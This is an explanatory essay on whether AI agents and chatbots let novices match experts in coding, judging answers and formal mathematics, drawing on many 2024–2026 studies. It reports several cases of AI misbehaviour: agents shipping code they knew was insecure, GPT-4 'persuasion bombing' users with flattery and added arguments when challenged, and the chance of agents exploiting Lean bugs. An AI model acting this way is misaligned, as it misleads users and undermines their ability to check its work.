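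METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, since the missing people and tasks were likely those AI helped most.

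Neither trial included novices, so we can't tell from them whether agents narrow the gap between novices and experts. The follow-up shows that an important benchmark, how well experts do without AI, is becoming harder to measure because experts may be unwilling to work without it.

### Equal websites, unequal understanding

A small trial with students comes closer to comparing skill levels. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer-science students 50 minutes to build a game similar to noughts and crosses. They randomly assigned half to an agent that edited the code directly. The other half had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to do most of the programming themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

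Students who scored higher on a background quiz built better games with the chatbot, but quiz scores no longer predicted the result when students used the agent, and nearly everyone did well. Chat tools had similarly narrowed the gap between the work of juniors and that of their stronger colleagues.

The differences returned when the researchers asked students about their own code. Those who had used the agent understood their code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and those with weaker backgrounds understood theirs least. All the students then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did only slightly better, even though it started with more complete games.

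How students used the agent may have mattered. The seven who accepted its changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through without review. These groups are tiny, and the first group already knew a little more. Still, a manager could not have told from the finished games alone who would be able to repair one.

Larger observational studies differ on who gains. Daniotti and colleagues analyzed 160,000 developers, using data up to the end of 2024, and found that experienced programmers got most of the benefit. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that beginners used AI for more of their code (37% versus 27%) but hardly became more productive. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers up to 2026 and found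 larger effects for the less active ones. Agents may have changed the pattern, but developers who rarely post code aren't necessarily beginners.

### Software that works but isn't safe

People who build an application without understanding the code can see whether a button works, but usually not whether a stranger could read their customers' data. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 publicly available web applications built almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable, a service that makes applications from written descriptions. It found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the applications, and rated about two-thirds of the 1,186 vulnerabilities it found as high or critical in severity.

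One healthcare provider's application exposed a large amount of customer information. In another application, the agent had left a note to add a password check later, but nobody added one, so the site would log in anyone who entered a registered email address. The owner could have tested the login page many times without noticing, because it always let them in.

More than half of the vulnerabilities (55.5%) broke a security rule that the user's request had not mentioned, such as checking permissions on the server. A professional might have asked for that check or looked for it afterwards. But Deng and colleagues did not know who had built the applications, and programmers use these tools too. They also did not audit a matching set of applications written by people. Their study therefore shows that software built this way is often unsafe, but not that non-programmers build less safe software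 than professionals.

They also reran the work that had introduced 70 of the vulnerabilities, changing one condition at a time. The baseline was a short request in non-expert language to a mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Change from the baseline | How often the vulnerability came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Request says the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
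| Agent gets a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Request contains detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

Beginners can apparently copy some of what an expert contributes. Asking for production-ready code, which anyone can do, helped much more than moving from the mid-range model to the strongest one. Adding technical detail to the request made the results worse. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed the detailed instructions literally and used less of its own judgement about security. They had deliberately left the security requirement out of every request, so a security expert would probably have done better. A beginner who borrows technical language without understanding it might do worse than one who describes the goal plainly.

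In about a fifth of the runs where the vulnerability came back, the agent recognised the risk but still delivered the unsafe code, often with a warning or a comment. Such a warning helps only users who understand it and act on it.

Code that works can still be insecure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the agent-written code that worked correctly.

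The evidence on upkeep is more encouraging, but it comes from projects that have experienced people involved. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 sets of proposed changes by five coding agents with 4,027 by people, all from popular open-source projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Over the 90 days after a project accepted them, the agents' changes needed no more follow-up work per line than the human ones. Projects later reversed 6.1% of the changes by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by the agent Devin, compared with 11.5% of those by people.

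In such projects, people may give agents well-defined jobs, and maintainers can reject bad code. Someone building a first application alone has neither protection. *Agentic Much?* (2026) cites a study in which projects had more complex code and more automatic warnings after adopting Cursor. Nobody seems to know what happens to a non-programmer's application after a year of changes.

### What more autonomous agents leave to the user

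Once someone has written down exactly what a program should do, a current agent may need very little help. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had agents build the same application 90 times from one detailed specification. The leading models scored close to the maximum of 42 points without human guidance. The specification already contained the user's knowledge, so the user could have added almost nothing during the work.

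Agents can also do more of the planning, including writing the specification. In a course described in *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), agents wrote both the specification and the code for students' projects. This left the students mainly with checking, where they felt weakest. Of the 33 who answered a survey, 55% did not believe they could fix an error without help, and 52% did not believe they could write tests. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers tend to do the planning themselves before the agent starts and check everything it produces.

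As agents get faster, the human part of the job can also limit how much anyone finishes. Demirer and colleagues estimate that adopting successive coding tools, up to and including autonomous agents, raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. They explain this with a model in which human effort is a poor substitute for the agent's output. A simplified version, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

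output = (½ × agent⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the human and agent contributions both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the agent's contribution raises output by 21%, and making it infinite raises output by only 26%. Doubling both contributions doubles output. The exponent of −3 reflects an estimate of how poorly one contribution replaces the other. That estimate comes from observational data and could change as agents take over more stages of the work.

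In this model, people contribute time as well as knowledge. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that code review became the bottleneck after firms adopted agents. Reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A firm could hire more reviewers, but beginners who can't judge the code would not relieve the bottleneck.

Experts can run into similar limits. In a trial published in December, Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), 400 randomly chosen social scientists were given access to Claude Code. Over the next six months, they began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. Papers take a long time, so an increase may still follow.

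As agents become more autonomous, it therefore probably matters less whether users know how to carry out a task, and more whether they know what to ask for and what a good result looks like. An agent that asked better questions could reduce the need for that knowledge too. In the Claude Code data, both software workers and others improved over seven months, but the five-point gap between them stayed the same.

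A large trial in India, described in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026), could provide a better test. In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an IT company to work without AI, with a weaker Claude model, or with a choice of models that included stronger ones. The 2,556 non-coders among them, from departments such as sales and marketing, all got AI. The researchers set the non-coders' unaided score to zero and also had the models attempt every task alone. No results seem to be public yet.

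Each participant was due to do half of the programming tasks from a formal specification and half from the transcript of an interview with a colleague who isn't a programmer. If the non-coders keep up with developers on the specifications but fall behind on the transcripts, that would suggest they still need expertise for planning. But both versions contain everything needed to pass the hidden tests, so the trial can't show whether a non-coder would notice a requirement that nobody had mentioned, such as the permission checks missing from so many of the audited applications.

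## Why is it hard for a beginner to tell a fluent answer from a correct one?

Anyone can judge the grammar, layout and tone of a language model's answer, but these are nearly always good, even when the content is wrong. Beginners often have nothing else to judge by. For example, the owner of one application could not tell from its login page, which looked like any other, that it let anyone log in with just a registered email address.

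An answer is fluent if it reads like the work of someone who knows the field. It is verified as correct if someone has confirmed it with a check that doesn't depend on how convincing it sounds, such as repeating a measurement or looking up the wording of a law. Experts can do many of these checks from memory in a second or two, but beginners often have little besides fluency to judge an answer by.

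### Why style used to be informative

Before language models, it was reasonable to judge work partly by its style. A person usually had to read a lot of tax law to write a page that sounded like a tax lawyer's, and people who have done that reading tend to make fewer mistakes about tax. *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a 2026 paper on AI and self-assessment, says that a novice's essay typically read like the work of a novice. Some people could fake expertise, but doing it well took so much study that few tried.

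Suppose that half of all reports are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones read professionally. The chance that a professional-sounding report is sound is then

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 82%

If AI makes 99% of both kinds of report read professionally, the chance falls to 50%, the same as before the reader opened the report. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how AI can make style useless for telling the two kinds apart without making the average report any worse.

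People who work alone usually notice when they are stuck, which is a sign to slow down or ask for help. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant, fluent answers weaken this signal and make people, especially novices, more likely to accept an answer without checking it.

### Four chances to go wrong

To get a correct result from an unreliable model, a person has to ask a good question, notice when the answer is wrong, reject it and replace it with something better.

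Beginners have trouble asking a good question because they don't know which details matter. In the British medical trial, for example, many people left out symptoms a doctor would have asked about. Many users also don't try again. People working on logic problems with ChatGPT tended to stop at one prompt, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

Readers usually notice an error by comparing the answer with something they already know. An accountant who reads that a supermarket keeps 40% of its sales as profit will suspect a mistake, because supermarkets keep only a few percent. A beginner may read the same sentence without pausing. Even beginners who feel some doubt can act on it only if they trust it over a detailed explanation from a system that has probably been right before.

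Finding out that a model's answer is wrong doesn't help a beginner much if they can't find a better one. On GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, experts with doctorates get 65% right, while skilled people from other fields get 34% even with access to the web, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. That is only nine points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

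### What the user adds to the model's answer

A simple formula combines the last three steps. Let

- p be the probability that the AI's answer is right,
- s be the share of wrong answers that the user rejects,
- f be the share of right answers that the user rejects by mistake,
- q be the probability that the user's own replacement is right.

Then

final accuracy = p(1 − f) + [pf + (1 − p)s]q

The first term is the right answers the user keeps. The square brackets contain all the answers the user rejects, right or wrong, and a share q of their replacements are right.

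Take a novice with s = 0.3, f = 0.2 and q = 0.1, and an expert with s = 0.8, f = 0.05 and q = 0.8. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the novice's accuracy is

0.6 × 0.8 + (0.12 + 0.12) × 0.1 = 0.48 + 0.024 = 0.50

The table gives the other results. These values are illustrative too.

| User | AI right 60% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Novice who checks | 0.50 | 0.78 |
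| Novice who accepts everything | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Expert who checks | 0.85 | 0.97 |

A novice who accepts everything has s = 0 and f = 0, so the formula reduces to p. Checking makes this novice worse off with either AI, and the loss is larger with the better AI because more of the answers the novice rejects are right. That may be why the biology novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

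Subtracting p from the formula gives the condition for the user to add anything at all:

(1 − p)sq > pf(1 − q)

The left side is the wrong answers that the user corrects, and the right side is the correct answers that the user makes wrong, as IG's technology specialists may have done when they edited good drafts. Out of every 100 answers from the AI that is right 60% of the time, the novice corrects 1.2 and makes 10.8 wrong, while the expert corrects 25.6 and makes 0.6 wrong.

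Being more suspicious of every answer doesn't solve the problem. If the novice becomes twice as likely to reject any answer, so that s = 0.6 and f = 0.4, accuracy with the 60% AI falls from 0.50 to 0.41. Experts do seem suspicious. *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026) cites a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which the most experienced developers were the most distrustful, with 20% highly distrusting the accuracy of AI and only 2.6% highly trusting it. But a beginner who copies their distrust without their knowledge will reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

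The table also suggests how a better model could bring beginners close to experts without teaching them anything. A novice who accepts everything is 25 points behind the expert with the 60% AI but only about two points behind with the 95% AI.

That result depends on several assumptions. The formula treats every answer as simply right or wrong and every error as equally serious, so a clumsy sentence counts as much as a fatal dose. It gives novices and experts the same p, although experts probably ask better questions. It assumes that users always replace what they reject, when they could leave a blank or ask somebody. It also keeps s, f and q fixed as the AI improves, but the obvious errors may disappear first, and the remaining ones could be hard even for experts. If the expert's s fell to 0.4 and q to 0.5, the expert would score 0.94 with the 95% AI, slightly worse than accepting everything.

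### Longer explanations win trust

Real people seem to be about as bad as the imaginary novice at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The questions covered academic and professional subjects, in which most participants had no expertise, and general trivia.

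Given one right answer and one wrong answer picked at random, people who read the models' normal explanations had more confidence in the right one about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which chatbot users normally don't see, were higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time. So these probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability that didn't reach the reader.

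In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. People trusted answers with longer explanations more, but the extra text did not help them pick out the right answers. Although length is not the same as fluency, it makes an answer look thorough, which may be enough to earn the trust of a reader who can't judge the content.

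On the multiple-choice questions, participants saw the model's answer and then gave their own. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, the model was right 39% of the time, compared with about 50% overall, so their doubts had some basis. But for every hundred answers they changed, they replaced 39 right answers with wrong ones and only 33 wrong answers with right ones, which left them slightly less accurate than the model.

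These figures give rough estimates of s and f. If participants changed 18% of the answers and 39% of those had been right, they rejected about 22% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones. They were about one and a half times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, the same ratio as for the imaginary novice.

### "Cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what people do when an AI assistant is confidently wrong, using short reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the main laboratory experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer on a randomly chosen set of puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others, each with a short rationale.

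People consulted the assistant on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and giving the right answer | 71.0% |
| AI available and giving the wrong answer | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. In their study, people with access to an AI assistant were 11.7 percentage points more confident than those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. Their average accuracy across the two kinds of puzzle in the study was only about five points higher than the control group's.

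The 79.8% figure probably overstates how often people surrendered. The assistant's wrong answers were the ones people are already tempted to give, so some participants would have made the same mistakes alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the assistant caused mistakes. The assistant was also far less reliable than participants had reason to expect, since nobody told them it would be wrong half the time. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that it can be sensible for people to defer to a system that is usually better than they are.

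With the values from this experiment (s = 0.202, f = 0.073, and q = 0.458 from the group without AI), the formula gives an accuracy of about 53% when the AI is right half the time, three points better than accepting every AI answer. Once the AI was right more than about 70% of the time, overriding it would no longer improve accuracy. These estimates are rough, because people who override the AI on a particular puzzle may be unusually good or bad at solving it.

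People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who did well on a fluid intelligence test were less likely to. The puzzles required no training in any field, so the experiment doesn't show how much expertise protects people. The pattern remained in two further experiments, one that added time pressure and one that paid people for correct answers and gave them immediate feedback.

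Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the research as evidence of a third mode of thinking that influences today's decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. A set of short puzzles is far from enough to establish that.

### Misjudging one's own score

People using AI can also misjudge how well they have done. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and required them to consult GPT-4o on each one. They thought they had got about 17 right, but they averaged about 13, roughly three more than people who had done the same problems without AI in an earlier study.

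Without AI, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. With AI, this pattern disappeared, and strong and weak performers overestimated themselves by similar amounts. People who knew more about AI judged their own scores more confidently and less accurately. Knowing about AI therefore didn't replace the ability to judge the work, much as the Boston Consulting Group consultants had not learned GPT-4's limits by using it.

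The first experiment took its comparison group from the earlier study, so differences between the two groups could have affected the result. Fernandes and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 452 people, including their own control group, and paid participants for judging their scores accurately. The researchers found the same pattern.

Overestimation matters because it affects whether people ask for help. On average, these participants expected to be wrong only 15% of the time, so they had less reason to show their work to a specialist than a novice who expects to be wrong a third of the time.

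### Arguing with the model

When users suspected a mistake and asked GPT-4 whether it was sure, it often tried harder to persuade them instead of correcting its answer. Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues call this pattern "persuasion bombing". They analysed 4,339 prompts that 72 Boston Consulting Group employees sent to the model while deciding which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment.

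Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes three stages in GPT-4's replies to consultants who questioned its recommendations. The first reply typically included more statistics in support of the recommendation. After further challenges, the replies contained apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. If the consultant still objected, the replies combined more kinds of appeal, including claims to credibility, arguments that seemed tighter, and language that treated the exchange as a partnership.

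Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that the study used a model from 2023 and that its business problem may not have a correct answer. The first objection is serious, because the study can't show how current models respond to a challenge. The second matters less for a beginner, because a reply that only adds arguments for a recommendation does little to help a user find its weaknesses, even if the recommendation is defensible.

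A challenge is informative only if the model backs down more often when it is wrong. Suppose that a model is right 60% of the time, and that it stands by 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. After it has stood by an answer, the chance that the answer is right is

0.54 / (0.54 + 0.32) = 63%

The conversation has raised the chance that the answer is correct by only three percentage points, but it may have raised the user's confidence by much more. A model that changed its answer whenever it was challenged would be just as uninformative. Experts can learn more from the same conversation because they can check each new argument.

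Beginners often recommend this kind of checking. In July and August 2023, Kellogg and colleagues interviewed 78 consultants with one or two years' experience who had just used GPT-4 on a business problem. They asked what problems AI might cause between juniors and their managers, and how to deal with those problems. MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues* reports that the juniors mostly suggested changing people's habits, such as by training users to check the results. Generative AI specialists were more likely to recommend changing the system, or using AI only where the organisation could tolerate its errors.

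According to The Decoder, the juniors seemed to understand the basic pitfalls, but their remedies relied too much on individual judgement. Telling people to validate the output works only if they can recognise a mistake. The study compared the juniors with AI specialists, so it doesn't show that the juniors' managers would have given better advice.

### How often leading models guess

A user who can't spot a wrong answer would be safer with a model that declined to answer rather than guessed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures whether models do this with questions on more than 40 topics, including law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), who introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*, point out that most benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining. If wrong answers lose no marks, a model scores higher on average by guessing than by leaving blanks.

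The firm's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is not the share of all answers that are wrong but

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a fully correct one. "Guessing rate" is a clearer name. Artificial Analysis published these figures in autumn 2026.

| Model and effort setting | Guessing rate |
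|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |

The first two figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (September 2026). In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so small differences between earlier and later figures may not be meaningful, although the difference between 4% and 59% clearly is.

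A model that rarely guesses doesn't necessarily know much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has a guessing rate of only 8%. Models that know a lot can also guess often. Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as the firm's description implies, the model is wrong on about 12% of questions. That would mean it guesses on a little more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right.

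Now compare it with an imaginary model that knows just as much but guesses only 4% of the time.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Same knowledge, 4% guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers per 100 questions | 79 | 79 |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | About 12 | About 1 |
| Share of these answers that are right | 87% | 99% |

A user who accepts every answer would get about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions from the first model and one from the second. The second model would leave about 20 questions without a full answer, but the user would usually know which ones and could take them to a specialist. An expert would notice many of the first model's mistakes, so the choice of model probably matters more to a novice.

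The questions are hard and test the model's own knowledge. Any of these models might be wrong much less often on everyday questions or with web search. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra was 2 to 4%, while Artificial Analysis's was 51%. Figures that far apart almost certainly measure different things. A beginner who saw only one figure could easily conclude that the model almost never makes things up, or that half its answers are false.

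### Can warnings, sources or a second model help?

Having the model state its uncertainty is the best tested of these remedies. Steyvers and colleagues wrote versions of the models' explanations that opened with the model stating that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People trusted the hesitant answers less. When the wording matched the model's internal probability that its answer was right, people became clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

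Their own answers did not become more accurate, however. The formula suggests why. Give the novice the expert's ability to spot errors, with s = 0.8 and f = 0.05, but leave q at 0.1. With the 60% AI, accuracy is then

0.57 + (0.03 + 0.32) × 0.1 = 0.605

This accuracy is much better than the novice's earlier 0.50, but almost the same as the novice would get by accepting every answer. If the novice instead passes the rejected questions to a specialist who gets 80% of them right, accuracy rises to 0.85. A good warning is therefore most useful to someone who can get help.

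The test was also partly a simulation, because participants saw explanations with all three levels of confidence and the researchers afterwards selected the cases in which the wording happened to fit. No participant spent weeks with a model whose warnings were reliable. That experience might have taught people when to seek help, whereas unreliable warnings could mislead them about when they need it.

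The evidence that links to sources help is weaker. The AI specialists in Kellogg and colleagues' study preferred models that provide them, but the study did not test whether links help users catch errors. They probably work best for simple facts, such as a date or the maximum dose of a drug, which a beginner can compare with the source. They are less useful when the mistake is in the reasoning, or when the source is genuine but doesn't apply to the case.

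Some researchers have instead tried to make people better at judging their own performance. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment with 704 people, some of whom got feedback on their own thinking, rewards for effort, or both. According to its title, the feedback made people rely less on the AI. But neither the feedback nor the rewards significantly improved how accurately people predicted their final test scores, or how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Participants underestimated their scores on average, so people who use AI are not always overconfident.

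A second model could check the first without relying on the user's knowledge. Walsh reports that Randazzo and colleagues advise companies to run "judge agents", AI systems that criticise the output of other AI systems, but their study did not test any. The biology novices could compare several models themselves, and they still often scored below the models alone.

Comparing answers from two models helps a beginner more when the models make different mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. If they give the same wrong answer on half of the questions they both get wrong, they agree on 66% of all questions, and 64 / 66, or 97%, of the shared answers are right. A beginner could then rely on a shared answer much more safely than on an answer from either model alone. But if the models make identical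 mistakes, perhaps because they learned from much the same text, they always agree and the shared answers are right only 80% of the time.

Even in the favourable case, the models disagree on about a third of the questions. The beginner must then choose between two fluent answers, and both may be wrong.

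## Can tests and proof checkers stand in for an expert reviewer?

In mathematics and programming, a computer program can sometimes check a result, so a beginner doesn't have to judge which of several fluent answers is right. If the check covers everything that matters, the beginner may not need to understand the result.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, theorems it has already accepted or a few basic axioms. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, allows proofs to use three standard axioms and forbids the command "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof.

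A novice with such a checker can reject every invalid proof and keep every valid one. This sorting is the hard part, according to the earlier accuracy formula. The AI can keep trying until a proof passes.

The check can even catch mistakes that researchers miss. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle, a tool from the company Harmonic, wrote in Lean. Only after Aristotle had finished did the researchers notice that a function in ChatGPT's draft didn't always send different inputs to different outputs, as the proof required. They had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary language to learn that it used a different function, which worked.

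The proof checker Lean can have bugs. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that people have recently found some that an agent could in principle exploit to "prove" anything. A proof can also redefine ordinary notation so that a theorem no longer means what it appears to mean. Mathematicians use extra tools, such as Comparator, to guard against this.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

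The kernel can't tell whether the statement is the one the user had in mind. Suppose that a beginner asks a model to prove the twin prime conjecture, according to which infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, like 11 and 13. The model puts this statement into Lean:

For every natural number N, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, such that (q − p)² ≤ 4.

In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, because natural numbers can't be negative. The order of p and q therefore affects the squared difference. The statement looks right because the order wouldn't matter in ordinary arithmetic, and two different primes above 2 can't be only one apart.

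With N = 10, p = 23 and q = 11, ordinary arithmetic gives (11 − 23)² = 144, which is more than 4. But in Lean's natural numbers, 11 − 23 = 0, and 0² ≤ 4. Any two primes above N work if q is the smaller one, so the statement follows from the ancient theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would be right to accept the proof, but the beginner would have learned nothing about twin primes. Declaring p and q as integers, which can be negative, fixes the statement, but someone has to know that it needs fixing.

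*Formal Conjectures* calls such errors misformalisations, and its contributors have fixed 291 of them. Some come from the translation into Lean, as here, and others from the original text, because mathematicians often leave out conditions they expect colleagues to assume. For example, attempts to formalise problem 978 by the mathematician Paul Erdős showed that the published question needed several extra conditions.

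Even specialists make these mistakes. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every addition to the collection, yet an audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that didn't match their source. Seven differed slightly in meaning but were no easier to prove, and four were impossible to prove as written. Only three were weaker than intended, which is the dangerous kind of error because a proof of the weaker statement could be mistaken for a proof of the original. A beginner who relies on a model's translation would probably do worse, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

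Specialists can also write the formal statement in advance. After a mathematician announced a solution to the Hopf problem, an old question in geometry, a formal proof confirmed it, using the statement already in the collection. Any number of novices can use one careful translation, but only for questions a specialist has already written down.

### What a passing test shows

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one, so it checks only that input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 585,000 years. A proof can cover every input, but programmers rarely write proofs for ordinary software.

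For a beginner, missing requirements are probably the bigger danger. Only a test of whether strangers could log in would have caught the login page that accepted any registered email address. If an agent writes both the program and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both, and every test will pass.

But people can write good tests without being able to program. An accountant, for example, can give the agent data from an unusual month for which they already know the correct figures.

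### Amateurs and Erdős problems

Erdős left more than 1,000 mathematical problems, which a website now collects. They suit amateurs who use AI because a specialist has already chosen the questions.

In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old who had no formal training in mathematics and had not been to university, solved problem 1196 by giving it to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, and specialists had tried and failed to solve it. "I didn't know what the problem was," Price told Scientific American in *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*.

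Price thought the answer looked right and sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge. Barreto saw that it was special and alerted experts. One of them, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, called the raw proof "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, then shortened the proof. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that Barreto also used software from Math, Inc. to formalise and check the proof.

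The software could confirm that the proof was valid, but it took mathematicians to see that the method was new to this kind of problem and might be useful elsewhere.

Barreto had already run into this trouble with problem statements in January. Problem 728 is to find how much a + b can exceed n if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to a. Some answers are trivial, because if a = n, the two products are equal for every b and the excess has no limit. Erdős presumably wanted to exclude such cases, but the wording on the website was vague.

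In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) recounts how Barreto had Aristotle turn an argument from GPT-5.2 Pro into a Lean proof, which Barreto announced on 4 January. Other users of the website decided that the proof settled only one reading of the question and counted it as a partial result. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version those users had agreed on, and by 6 January he had a formal proof of that too.

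Sothanaphan calls this the first Erdős problem regarded as fully solved by an AI system on its own, because no human supplied a mathematical idea. But people decided what the problem was, searched for earlier solutions and worked with ChatGPT to turn the Lean code into a readable paper. Carl Pomerance, an expert on related questions, then found he could get a similar result by extending his own earlier work.

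Price is the clearest novice here. Barreto was studying mathematics, and Benjamin Grayzel, who used Gemini 3 Pro to solve problem 659, was a master's student in computer science, according to Dartmouth's *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem* (2026). All three became known because they succeeded, so their cases can't show how often an amateur's proof is right. Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, told Castelvecchi that AI can produce convincing proofs whose mistakes take a long time to find.

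A Lean proof would spare referees much of that work, but not every tool can produce one. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems. Another system, Aristotle, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

### Who directed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem?

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked version. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, Tianyi Peng.

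Peng was more an outsider than a beginner. 量子位's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, a Chinese news report, describes him as a former informatics-olympiad competitor with an MIT doctorate who researches reinforcement learning, AI agents and tools for formalisation. His mathematical input consisted of occasional instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". Someone who had never heard of a Jacobian, a geometric object that the proof uses, would probably not have written that.

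His knowledge of formalisation probably mattered more. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had built with colleagues at Columbia University. The platform links all the statements in a single tree and tracks which theorems depend on which, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory where Peng works.

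*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried again in November without Prove2Me or a researcher steering the work.

| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output (tokens, or pieces of words) | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
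| Researcher's direction during the run | Occasional instructions | None |

The agents in the second run received 60 statements to prove, 59 of which were intermediate steps toward the theorem, along with the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results from the September proof. These materials already contained much of the planning, so the run doesn't show that a novice could have started it from nothing.

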